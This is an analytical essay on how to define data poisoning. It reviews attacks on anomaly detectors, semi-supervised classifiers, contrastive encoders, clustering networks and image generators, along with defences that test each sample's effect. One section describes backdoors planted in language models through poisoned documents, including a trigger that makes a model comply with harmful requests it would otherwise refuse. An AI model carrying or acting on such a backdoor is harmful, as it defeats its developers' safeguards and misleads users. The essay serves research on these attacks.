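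| Relative displacement | Attack points needed if the detector keeps all data | Attack points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | About 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | About 19,086 | 3,000 |

A detector that keeps every sample adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov also examined a detector that discards the old sample most similar to the new one, which keeps the window varied. In simulations, the displacement still grew linearly, and for data with many features it grew faster than i/n.

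### The pull of ordinary traffic

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. On a busy server most traffic comes from other people, and it pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a fraction v of the traffic, attack points push the centre forward by v·r/n in an average step. Ordinary traffic pulls it back by (1 − v)·D·r/n, which increases as the centre moves away from its starting point. The push and the pull balance when

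D = v/(1 − v)

The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. At v = 5%, the cap is about 0.053 radii. The attacker needs half of the traffic to move the centre by one radius and three quarters of it to move the centre by three radii.

This result assumes that the detector learns from all ordinary traffic, which Kloft and Laskov admit is artificial. As the region moves, some ordinary inputs fall outside it. The detector flags them and stops learning from them, so ordinary traffic pulls the region back less, and the attacker can move it faster.

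Their remedy is a limit on false alarms. If the share of ordinary traffic that the detector flags exceeds a limit α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. The cap on the expected displacement then becomes

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v = 5%, this is about 0.058 for a limit of 0.5% and 0.080 for a limit of 2.5%. The operator has to estimate the false-alarm rate, and Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. The operator doesn't have to know about missed attacks, which raise no alarm to investigate.

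### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks from 20 classes. They generated the attacks with Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing, and adjusted them to share the common features of ordinary requests, so that they differed only in their malicious content.

In one experiment the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector learned from 250 requests and, at each update, discarded the old request most similar to the new one. The researchers picked one attack from each class and added attack points until the detector accepted it. They never had to overwrite more than 35% of the training data, or about 88 requests.

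They then calculated how much of the traffic an attacker would need to control if other people were also using the server. With 1,000 training requests, the attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. The share needed ranged from 5.5%, for an attack on the WebAdmin program, to 15.2%, for an attack on Microsoft's web server through its WebDAV feature. An attacker with 5% therefore could not expect to get any of the 20 classes through. In a simulation of the WebDAV attack, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%, which is consistent with the calculated 15.2%.

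These distances are so short that keeping all the data would hardly help the defender. By the formulas above, a displacement of 0.179 takes 179 attack points with a fixed window of 1,000 and about 196 with unlimited memory. The exponential growth in the number of attack points required only matters for targets much further away.

### The case for calling it an error

The WebDAV attack is malicious whatever the training data contains, and the attacker knows this even if the victim never finds out. The detector's output for this request is therefore either right or wrong, whereas a clustering may have no correct answer.

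The wide form of the error-based definition includes a single chosen misclassification, so it covers Kloft and Laskov's attack. It also covers the attacker who failed with 14% of the traffic, because the definition depends on what the attacker was trying to do.

The training data is arguably labelled too. A detector that learns what is normal treats everything in its training set as normal, which amounts to giving every sample the same label. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the detector implicitly relabels attack samples as normal when they end up in the training data. Poisoning would then be a kind of mislabelling, much as it is for a spam filter.

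That argument works for real attacks inserted into the training set, but less well for the attack points Kloft and Laskov describe, which need not be harmful. They suggest hiding the crafted content in a part of a web request that servers should ignore. Such a request doesn't harm the server, so "normal" is arguably its correct label.

These attacks barely change overall error, which is what the narrow form measures. If poisoning causes one extra miss in 1,000 test inputs, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in network intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training samples. Performance on clean inputs stayed close to normal.

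### Displacement without an error

Suppose the attacker needs a displacement of 0.179 and has reached 0.170. The detector would still flag the target, and a test set may show no new errors. But with a fixed window of 1,000 samples and no other traffic, the detector will accept the target after nine more attack points. The detector is therefore damaged before the attacker sends the target input.

A defender of the error-based definition can reply that displacement matters only because of the error it leads to. The formula contains the arrow a, which points at the target, so displacement can't be measured without a target. If the centre moves at right angles to a, D stays at zero however far it moves. On this view, displacement is a smooth substitute for an error count that changes in jumps, as the hinge loss was in the 2012 attack on support vector machines.

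This reply is largely right about Kloft and Laskov's attacker, but the hinge loss requires a correct label for every validation sample, while displacement requires only an input that somebody wants the detector to accept, whether or not it is malicious. Suppose an employee's unusual but legitimate program keeps setting off alarms, and the employee feeds the detector crafted data until they stop. The mathematics is the same as in the attack, yet the detector has become more accurate on that input. The error-based definition doesn't count this as poisoning, and under the control-based definition the answer depends on whether the employee acted maliciously.

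### Tilting a traffic monitor

Researchers had already poisoned a more complicated detector, the traffic monitor on the Abilene network, and they too described the attacker's aim as causing an error. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) asked whether an attacker could mislead such a monitor into "misclassifying anomalous flows". *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports the attack in full.

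The monitor uses principal component analysis to split each five-minute measurement into a part along the four directions of greatest variation and a remainder. It raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. During the week before, while the monitor is collecting training data, the attacker adds junk traffic to the same route in uneven amounts. This makes traffic on that route vary more, so the directions the monitor learns turn towards it.

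A simplified case with one normal direction shows why this hides the flood. Suppose the flood has size 10 and lies at right angles to the normal direction, so all of it is remainder. If the attacker turns the normal direction 60 degrees towards the flood, the remainder shrinks to 10 × cos 60°, or 5. A monitor with a threshold of 6 would have caught the flood before the poisoning but now misses it.

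Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the attacker raised average traffic on the route's links by 10%, the result depended on what the attacker knew:

- An attacker who could see only the traffic entering at one point, and added junk when it was already heavy, raised the miss rate to 28%. The 2008 paper had reported 24% for this method.
- An attacker who could see all traffic, including future traffic, raised it to 38%. The researchers considered this unrealistic and included it as a worst case.

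A patient attacker can add less traffic at a time. In simulations where the attacker increased traffic on the route by 5% each week, the monitor missed half of the floods after three weeks. Before retraining, the monitor discarded anything it had flagged, but at this pace it discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic. To reach the same miss rate in one week, the attacker had to add about 18%. These tests used simulated traffic because the real network changed too much from week to week for the monitor to work consistently.

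The miss rate is a classification error, so these experiments fit the error-based definition well. But the researchers could compute it only by creating the labels themselves. They planted a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute window of a week. For harmless examples, they fitted a smooth curve to the traffic and chose windows in which the real traffic stayed close to it. The labels for normal traffic therefore came from a second model of normality. Huang and colleagues' general description of attacks includes an evaluator that compares each prediction with its true label, but a network operator has no such evaluator.

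An operator could test the monitor with artificial floods, as the researchers did. That would probably reveal this attack, since the poisoned route would stand out from the other 143. It would help less with a detector meant to catch attacks nobody has seen before, because the operator wouldn't know what to simulate.

A limit on false alarms would not stop this attack either. As the attacker added more junk traffic, the monitor's false alarms fell along with its detections, so an operator would have seen fewer alarms. With 20% extra traffic, the monitor performed close to random guessing on the poisoned routes.

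Rubinstein and colleagues also say that poisoning is intended to make an algorithm learn the wrong model, and they built their defence around this idea. Their version of the monitor measures the spread of traffic with medians, so a small amount of bad data can't turn its directions very far, and this stability doesn't require labels.

### Contaminated training data

Later researchers mostly mixed recorded attacks into the training data instead of designing attack points. Nkashama and colleagues did this with six deep-learning detectors and three datasets of simulated network traffic. They scored each detector by F1, a measure for classifiers that combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged). The table gives average F1 scores over 20 runs, first with clean training data and then with 12% contamination.

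| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| Autoencoder | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.1 → 81.1 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
| DAGMM | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
| DSEBM | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |
| DUAD | 96.6 → 88.0 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| NeuTraLAD | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |

DUAD, which regroups its training data as it learns and drops suspicious samples, lost almost no performance on NSL-KDD. It lost much more on the newest dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where some attacks look very similar to normal traffic.

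On KDDCUP, putting attacks into the training data made DSEBM raise more false alarms, not miss more attacks. Its precision fell from 94.1% to 86.7%, while its recall stayed at about 99%. This is surprising because training on attacks should teach a detector to accept them. The result probably depends on the threshold, which the researchers set for the best F1 score using labelled test data. With a higher threshold, the same detector would raise fewer false alarms and miss more attacks. Whether the damage looks like an integrity or an availability violation can therefore depend on a threshold that the victim has to choose without labels.

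Nkashama and colleagues also contaminated the autoencoder's training data with one type of attack at a time, at 1%. After contamination with traffic from bots, which are hijacked computers under an attacker's control, the detector missed every bot attack, and its F1 score fell from 63% to 53%. Denial-of-service traffic lowered the score further, to 50%, so judging by the overall score alone would make the bot contamination seem less harmful.

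*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also found that the match between the contamination and the later anomaly mattered. It tested a detector that compares inputs to an image classifier with a trusted reference set, using images carrying a backdoor trigger as the anomalies. Without contamination, the detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal input, was 0.984. It fell to 0.971 when 2% of the reference set carried the same trigger, and to 0.931 at 5%. When 2% carried a different trigger, it was 0.983. As with relative displacement, the damage is in a particular direction, and a test reveals it only if it includes anomalies in that direction.

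Ozbek and colleagues compared 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. Three of them judge an input by its nearest neighbours in the training data. Adding random attack samples equal to 1% of the training set cut these three detectors' F1 scores from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40, probably because a single attack sample in the training data is enough to give similar attacks a close neighbour. Another detector, an isolation forest, lost no performance at any contamination level they tried, up to 10%. But it had missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data, so an attacker had less to gain by poisoning it.

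Detectors based on principal component analysis also held up well, losing at most 0.045. The apparent conflict with the Abilene results may come from how the data was contaminated. Rubinstein and colleagues designed their junk traffic to turn the monitor's directions, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added recorded attacks without tailoring them to any detector. Such tests are probably a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Ozbek and colleagues also favoured the victim by resetting the detector's threshold after each contamination, using clean, labelled data that included attacks.

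Contaminated training data can even improve a detector's score. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) replaced up to 16% of the normal images used to train industrial inspection systems with images of defective products. The best of the six methods fell from 89.2% to 84.7% AUROC, but the weakest rose from 71.6% to 78.5%. Judged by classification error alone, tampering with the weakest system in this way would count as an improvement.

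### Anomalous or malicious

Calling a missed attack a misclassification assumes that the detector's task is to recognise attacks, but Kloft and Laskov define the task as deciding whether an input is unlikely to come from the same distribution as the training data. A poisoned detector may do this correctly, because the target does resemble the training data once the attacker has filled that data with points close to the target. Labelling the target "normal" is then wrong only if the detector is supposed to decide whether the input is malicious.

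One can reasonably reply that the detector should compare inputs with untampered data, but this changes the standard of correctness. The detector is then judged against an untampered detector, as a clustering is judged against a reference clustering, and the damage is how far its behavior departs from what it would have been without tampering.

Anomalous data can be harmless, as in KDDCUP, one of the datasets in the 2022 tests. About 80% of its connections are attacks. Nkashama and colleagues wanted normal data to be the majority, so they swapped the labels. The detectors therefore learned from attack traffic and had to flag ordinary connections as anomalies. This is a fair test of whether a detector can spot rare data, but a "missed attack" in the KDDCUP results is a harmless connection that the detector failed to flag.

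Malware changes over time, so companies use drift detectors to find out when new programs no longer resemble those their malware classifier learned from. These detectors don't judge whether a program is malicious, and a harmless program can be as unfamiliar as a new virus. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, which have a different purpose and use different techniques. If an attacker stops the drift detector from raising alerts, the classifier may still label the next program correctly, but its operators lose the warning that it is out of date.

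## Where the harm lies when a model learns features or generates data

Many models that learn from unlabelled data turn images into features for other programs to use, or produce new images and text. Unlike a drift detector, they don't give a yes-or-no answer about each input. An attacker can damage these models too, but it is less obvious where, or whether, a misclassification would occur.

### Unlabelled data in a classifier

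The error-based definition fits best when the unlabelled data helps to train a classifier. In semi-supervised learning, the algorithm starts from a few labelled examples, predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and trains on its own predictions. Nicholas Carlini attacked this process in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*.

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of a horse as a bird. The attacker picks a bird photograph that is in the labelled set and uploads a series of blends between the two:

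blend = (1 − α) × bird + α × horse, with α running from 0 to 1

The classifier soon learns the labelled bird. The first blend looks almost the same, so the classifier predicts "bird" for it too, and the algorithm treats that prediction as a label once the classifier is confident enough. The next blend then has a close neighbour labelled "bird", and the label spreads along the series until it reaches the horse. In one training run that Carlini tracked, the classifier had learned the first image after ten epochs (rounds of training) and gave the target the attacker's label after 80. The blends work much like bridge points in a clustering.

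Across three image datasets and the three most accurate algorithms of the time, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, and in 91% with 0.5%. Each combination had only eight attempts because a single training run could take days, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results. The classifiers kept their normal accuracy on other images. More accurate algorithms were easier to attack. Carlini suspects this is because they extract more meaning from unlabelled data.

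An attempt counted as a success if the classifier gave the chosen image the chosen wrong label, so the wide form of the error-based definition covers these attacks. Attackers who knew none of the labelled examples got the label they wanted only about half the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. But all of these attacks made the classifier mislabel the target image, which would be enough for an attacker who didn't care which wrong label it received.

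Some of the damage is still hard to describe as error. When the series of bird-horse blends had too few images near the target, the attacker's label, "bird", spread about nine tenths of the way to the target and stopped. The classifier still labeled the target correctly. It had learned to call the blends before that point birds, but a half-and-half blend has no correct label.

### Encoders and the classifiers built on them

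In contrastive learning, there may be no classifier until long after the poisoning. The training program trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features. It uses no labels. Instead, it makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, flipping and recolouring, then adjusts the encoder so that both copies get similar features. Other people later use the features for their own "downstream" tasks, for instance by training a small classifier on the features of a few labelled images.

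Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, planted a backdoor by exploiting random cropping. Their attacker joins a picture of the target class, such as a dog, side by side with an unrelated picture that has the trigger in its centre. A random crop often falls entirely within one picture. If one crop shows only the dog and the other only the trigger and its surroundings, training pushes the encoder to give them similar features.

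The researchers poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and then trained downstream classifiers on the encoders' features. Depending on the contrastive method, these classifiers assigned 65% to 97% of images with the trigger to the target class. They were about as accurate on ordinary images as classifiers built on clean encoders.

A high success rate doesn't always mean that poisoning caused the errors. Chen and colleagues also tested BLTO, an earlier attack that designs its triggers by simulating the victim's training. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, it succeeded about 99% of the time. But its triggers resembled the target class so closely that they also worked 80% to 90% of the time on clean encoders. Most of the errors were therefore evasion, which could only be detected by comparison with a clean encoder.

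Success also depends on the downstream task. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) describes an attacker who picks a target class without knowing what other classes the downstream task will contain. In three tasks that included the target class, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Dai, Gao and colleagues (*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, 2026) later tested it and five other attacks under the same conditions, with "truck" as the target class and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. CorruptEncoder succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than chance. They suggest that the attack relies on the target class being absent from the encoder's training data, and that the thousands of ordinary trucks in CIFAR-10 interfered with the link between the trigger and the class. BLTO and the attack by Chen and colleagues still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

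A backdoor can also cause errors in a task that the attacker didn't plan for. In one experiment in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the encoder learned from CIFAR-100 and the downstream classifier sorted images from CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The classifier was 53.3% accurate on clean images but 18.1% on images with the trigger. It put most of the images with the trigger in a single wrong class, possibly the one whose features lay closest to those of the original target.

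In all these experiments, researchers found the damage by counting a classifier's errors, but the attack had changed the encoder before anyone trained a classifier. Dai and colleagues found a sign of this change: images with the trigger had features packed unusually close together, whatever the images showed. Measuring this density requires some images and the trigger, but no labels.

Secret triggers have been proposed as watermarks for datasets. The owner adds images containing a trigger before publishing the dataset. If someone trains an encoder on it without permission, the owner can send the encoder images with the trigger and check whether their features cluster. The owner changes the data as an attacker would, and the encoder learns the same association. Under the control-based definition, only the lack of malice keeps this from being poisoning. Under the error-based definition, it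 isn't poisoning because the owner wants evidence of unauthorized training, and a downstream classifier's mistakes would be a side effect.

### A backdoor that scrambles clusters

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* applies a similar method to a network that assigns images to clusters. The attacker's stated aim is to corrupt the structure of the clusters "rather than enforcing label-level misclassification". The attacker might merge unrelated images into one cluster, scatter images that belong together, or move images with the trigger into a particular cluster.

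The network is trained to give two altered copies of an image similar features and to assign both copies to the same cluster. The trigger is a small patch of random colours, large enough to survive most cropping and recolouring. When both copies contain the patch, matching them by the patch is easier than matching them by what the picture shows, so the network learns the patch as a feature. Different images with the same patch then get similar features and tend to land in the same cluster. The clustering goal reinforces this by rewarding consistent assignments.

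Consistent with this explanation, a medium-sized trigger of 50 × 50 pixels did the most damage in tests. The researchers suggest that cropping and recolouring weaken smaller triggers, while larger ones interfere with the rest of the image.

In the main experiments, the researchers gave each class its own trigger during training, then put the wrong triggers on the test images. For example, a picture of one breed of dog might carry the trigger for another. The attacker in their scenario has no labels, but the researchers used the true classes to decide which training images got which trigger. A real attacker would have to sort the images by eye or use a simpler attack. When the researchers poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, the attack still worked but did less damage, lowering accuracy to 80.5% instead of 73.3%.

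The table gives results with 10% of the training images poisoned. Each cell shows the score out of 100 on clean images, then on images with a trigger.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Adjusted Rand index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 (10 classes) | 88.4 → 73.3 | 82.1 → 51.7 | 85.9 → 55.7 |
| ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) | 25.1 → 10.1 | 23.1 → 2.1 | 40.6 → 6.4 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 76.5 → 10.4 | 61.6 → 17.6 | 68.5 → 43.6 |

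Adding the triggers to images lowered an unpoisoned network's accuracy by at most half a point, so the damage came from training. The attack was better hidden on some datasets than on others. The poisoned network was 25.1% accurate on clean dog pictures, compared with 36.6% for an unpoisoned one, and a developer with labels might have noticed the difference.

All three scores in the table compare the clusters with the true classes, so they require labels. The researchers could have measured the attack's effect without labels by using the adjusted Rand index or normalised mutual information to compare the network's clusters for the same images with and without the triggers.

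Accuracy is different because it requires matching each cluster to a class. On STL-10, it fell to 9.3% with 5% of the images poisoned and to 8.4% with 20%. If the researchers had chosen the best matching again after poisoning, accuracy would have been at least 10%, because with ten clusters and ten classes, there are ten matchings that together count each image as correct exactly once. They probably kept the matching they had found on clean images, unless the figures contain a mistake.

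If they did keep it, their accuracy score treats each cluster as a named class and counts misclassifications, which the attacker was supposedly not trying to cause. Such a score can also exaggerate the damage, since it would fall even if the triggers only made two whole classes swap clusters. But a swap alone can't explain the STL-10 results, because the adjusted Rand index also fell sharply.

The researchers also tested distillation as a defence. They trained the poisoned network to copy the cluster assignments of a "teacher" network trained without poisoned images. For this they used clean, unlabelled images that had been checked by hand and made up about 10% of the dataset. After 50 epochs, accuracy on ImageNet-10 images with triggers had risen from 73.3% to 85.8%, and the adjusted Rand index from 51.7 to 74.8. The defence recovered about five sixths of the lost accuracy and about three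 quarters of the loss in the index.

This defence doesn't require labels or knowledge of the attacker's aim. But it does require a teacher network trained on clean data, and anyone who has a good one could use it instead of the poisoned network. The defence would make more sense if the only clean network available were noticeably worse than the poisoned one on ordinary images, but the researchers did not test that case.

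### A false pattern in generated images

A clustering network at least assigns each input to a cluster, but an image generator usually starts from random noise, and there is no correct picture for a given noise sample. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) attacked generators by changing how often two features appear together without changing how often each one appears overall.

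Take 100 portraits, of which half show a hat and half show glasses, with no relation between the two. The attacker replaces ten portraits that show only a hat with ten that show both. The attacker also replaces ten that show only glasses with ten that show neither. As shares of the whole set, the four combinations change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Glasses only | 0.25 | 0.15 |
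| Hat only | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| All with a hat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All with glasses | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no features is

(neither × both − glasses only × hat only) / √(hat × no hat × glasses × no glasses)

Before the attack this is (0.0625 − 0.0625)/0.25, or 0. Afterwards it is (0.1225 − 0.0225)/0.25, or 0.4. Hats and glasses now tend to appear together, although the total number of each is unchanged.

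Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. They used photographs of faces and of food and trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each comparison. Classifiers then detected the features in the generated images. The last column compares image quality using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely the generated images as a whole resemble the training images.

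| Pair of features | Generator | Correlation, clean model | Correlation, poisoned model | Image quality after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 | Worse |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 | Worse |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 | No significant change |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 | No significant change |
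| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 | No significant change |
| Vanilla, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 | Better |

The correlation rose in every case, though only slightly for olive oil and eggs. None of the individual features became significantly more or less common. The researchers describe the quality scores as nearly identical, although their tests found a significant difference in three of the six comparisons. They add that a victim would have no clean model to compare with and so would probably miss a small difference. In a related attack on the average colours of the face images, the scores of clean and poisoned GANs all settled at about 6.

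A more basic problem is that the quality score compares each generator's output with the data that generator was trained on. A poisoned generator therefore scores better when it faithfully reproduces the poisoned data, including the false pattern.

The attacker in these experiments controlled much of the training data, replacing 58% of the images in the case of cheekbones and gender. The effect was weaker when the attacker controlled less. In the GAN experiment on mouths and lipstick, which varied the attacker's share of the data, the correlation was significantly higher once that share reached 10%, but not at 5%. Few attackers could replace a tenth of a large dataset, but an attacker who publishes their own dataset controls all of it.

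The harm is in the generated portraits as a collection. No single portrait is wrong, since some people do wear both a hat and glasses. The harm matters because people use generated data in place of sensitive records such as medical images. If an attacker links a diagnosis to one sex, a researcher who studies the generated records may report a relationship that doesn't exist among real patients.

### Language models that produce gibberish

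Changing a generator's behaviour can take far less data if the attacker uses a trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on every model size they tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

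The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the more improbable a text is to a model. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. They had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because at that level the text was noticeably worse. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training for every model size.

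This measure compares a model's output with other output from the same model, so it doesn't require a correct answer. This suits text generation, because a piece of text has countless acceptable continuations.

They also tried two other backdoors and measured the success of each differently. One made a model switch from English to German, and they counted how often it did so after the trigger. The German text might be good but still useless to the reader. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. This backdoor is the closest to classification, since the model in effect sorts requests into those it will answer and those it won't. Even here, another language model had to judge whether each response was a refusal.

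The gibberish backdoor may threaten finished products less than these results suggest. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

### Recasting the harm as an error

A defender of the error-based definition can reply that all these harms are errors on some task. A model that produces gibberish fails at the task of writing sensible text, and a false link between a diagnosis and one sex will mislead a classifier that predicts the diagnosis. It is hard to see why a change to a model that affects no task should count as harm.

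The reply works well for many encoder backdoors. An attacker who picks "dog" as the target class wants a later classifier to label other inputs as dogs, even if nobody has built that classifier yet. The clustering experiments also give the reply some support, since the researchers used class labels to measure damage to cluster structure.

Defining poisoning by misclassification works less well for language models, because counting bad outputs is not the same as counting misclassified inputs. A judge can sort a model's texts into sensible and nonsensical, but then the judge is doing the classifying, and the model has not misclassified any input.

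The portraits also show that the verdict depends on the task. Suppose the generator has reproduced the poisoned data exactly, and a company trains a classifier on its portraits to guess from a person's hat whether they wear glasses. The classifier learns to answer "glasses" for everyone with a hat and "no glasses" for everyone else. It is right 70% of the time on more portraits from the same generator. On real people it is right 50% of the time, but so is a classifier trained on clean data, because wearing a hat is unrelated to wearing glasses. So the poisoning causes no extra errors on real people, and it appears to improve accuracy on the generated portraits.

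However, someone who asks whether hats and glasses go together will get the wrong answer. Calling this a misclassification, because the user put the pair in the class "related" when it belongs in "unrelated", would make every false conclusion a misclassification. The definition would then lose its main advantage, an error rate that is easy to measure, because the test set here would consist of a single question that somebody would first have to think of.

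The error-based definition requires that the attacker tamper with data to cause misclassification. But someone who wants to ruin a rival's encoder may have no particular task in mind, and may not know what the rival's customers will use it for. Someone who plants a false pattern in a public dataset has succeeded as soon as a generator reproduces it, even if nobody has decided what to do with the generated images.

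## What defenders miss when they check only for misclassification

Defenders who define poisoning as causing misclassification will naturally test a suspicious sample by checking whether it makes the model less accurate. This test works well against some attacks, but it requires correct labels, and it can miss an attack even when the defender has them.

### Testing each sample for harm

Reject On Negative Impact is a defence of this kind. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed it for SpamBayes. For each new email, the defender does the following:

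1. Draw 20 labelled emails at random as a small training set, and 50 more as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many of the 50 validation emails each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the difference.
5. Leave the new email out of the real training data if it makes the filter much worse.

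The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, which fills emails with common words. They added each email to a training set of 20 and counted how many of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in each validation set the filter still recognised. Every dictionary email reduced that number by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught every attack email and raised no false alarms. The small training set helps, because one email among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000.

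The defence failed against the focused attack, which aims to block one particular future message. The defence measures overall error on a validation set that doesn't include that message, so the damage doesn't show up. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the target message's words changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time. The wide form of the error-based definition does cover this attack, since it causes a misclassification the attacker chose.

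### The same test without labels

Mohus and Li list Reject On Negative Impact among the defences that seem to apply only to classification. This is true of the original version, but most of its steps have a counterpart in clustering:

| Step | Spam filter | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Choose training data | Emails with labels | Samples without labels |
| Choose validation data | Emails with correct labels | A fixed set of samples to watch |
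| Train with and without the candidate | Two filters | Two clusterings |
| Compare the results | Difference in errors | Distance between the two groupings of the watched samples |
| Decide | Reject if errors rise too much | Reject if the grouping changes too much |

The clustering version of the test measures how much a sample changes the grouping, but not whether the change is negative, and some changes are improvements. For example, a new piece of malware that shares code with two families may reveal that they are one family. An analyst would want to keep that sample, but the test would reject it for joining two clusters.

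Testing samples one at a time also misses attack points that only work together. Suppose single-linkage clustering with a cut-off of 3 produces the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {9, 10, 11}. If an attacker adds only 4.5, it joins the first cluster, and if the attacker adds only 6.5, it joins the second. Neither point alone changes how the original points are grouped, but adding both links the two clusters into one. The defender can catch the second point by keeping the first in the data during the next test, but a random draw of 20 samples would often leave the first point out.

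### Comparison with an earlier clustering

An analyst who trusts an earlier clustering can add the new samples, run the algorithm again and see how much the old samples' cluster assignments have changed. The earlier clustering stands in for the reference clustering, which a victim normally lacks.

Comparing how the old samples are clustered before and after new data is added should reveal an attack that breaks up existing clusters, but it can miss an obfuscation attack, which hides new samples in an existing cluster. If the obfuscation attack works perfectly, the old samples are grouped exactly as before, so the distance between the two clusterings, measured on those samples, is zero.

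Slow attacks are also hard to detect. Mohus and Li describe attacks that gradually pull a clustering towards a chosen point by feeding it altered samples. An analyst who compares each week's clustering with the previous week's may see only small changes. A comparison with last year's would show the full shift, but mixed with a year of real changes in malware.

The analyst must also be sure that the earlier data was clean. Mohus and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that a guaranteed clean dataset exists. The distillation defence for clustering networks has the same weakness.

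### Stability under resampling

Defenders can also rerun the algorithm on random subsets of the data, or after small random changes, and trust the clusters that keep reappearing. This requires neither labels nor an earlier clustering. However, Biggio and colleagues warn that findings on clustering stability don't transfer directly to attacks, because an attacker's changes are not random noise. They still expect a stable clustering to withstand some untargeted disturbances.

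The researchers' bridge points broke apart malware and digit clusters that would have looked stable in a test with random points. They add that more features protect a clustering against random points, by making them easier to isolate, but leave it much more vulnerable to well-designed points.

Resampling can still expose a simple attack that is already in the data. Suppose the attacker has added 4 to the numbers 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and the algorithm joins numbers up to 3 apart. The analyst leaves out one number at a time and reruns the clustering. Every run gives a single cluster except the one without the 4, which gives two, so the 4 looks suspicious. The attacker can defeat this check by also adding 4.1, because either number alone is enough to join the two groups.

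### Counting samples, features and pairs

Defenders can also examine the data without training a model. Mohus and colleagues describe a deliberately simple detector that compares a dataset with known statistics of the clean version. They grade the detector, and the attacks it can detect, by what the detector counts. In the table, N is the number of samples and M is the number of features.

| Level | What the detector counts | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
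|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Samples | N | Nothing (it stores one number) |
| 1 | How often each feature appears | N × M | M |
| 2 | How often each pair of features appears together | N × M² | M² |

The attack that links hats with glasses gets past the first two levels. Only level 2 reveals that more portraits now show both.

Mohus and colleagues prove that such attacks never change the frequency of a single feature. The attacker adds some share ε to the portraits with both features and to those with neither, and subtracts it from the portraits with only one. The share with a hat is then

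(hat only − ε) + (both + ε) = hat only + both

which is what it was before. They also show that an attacker can change the correlation between two continuous features by swapping values between samples. The dataset still contains the same values, so the average and spread of each feature stay the same.

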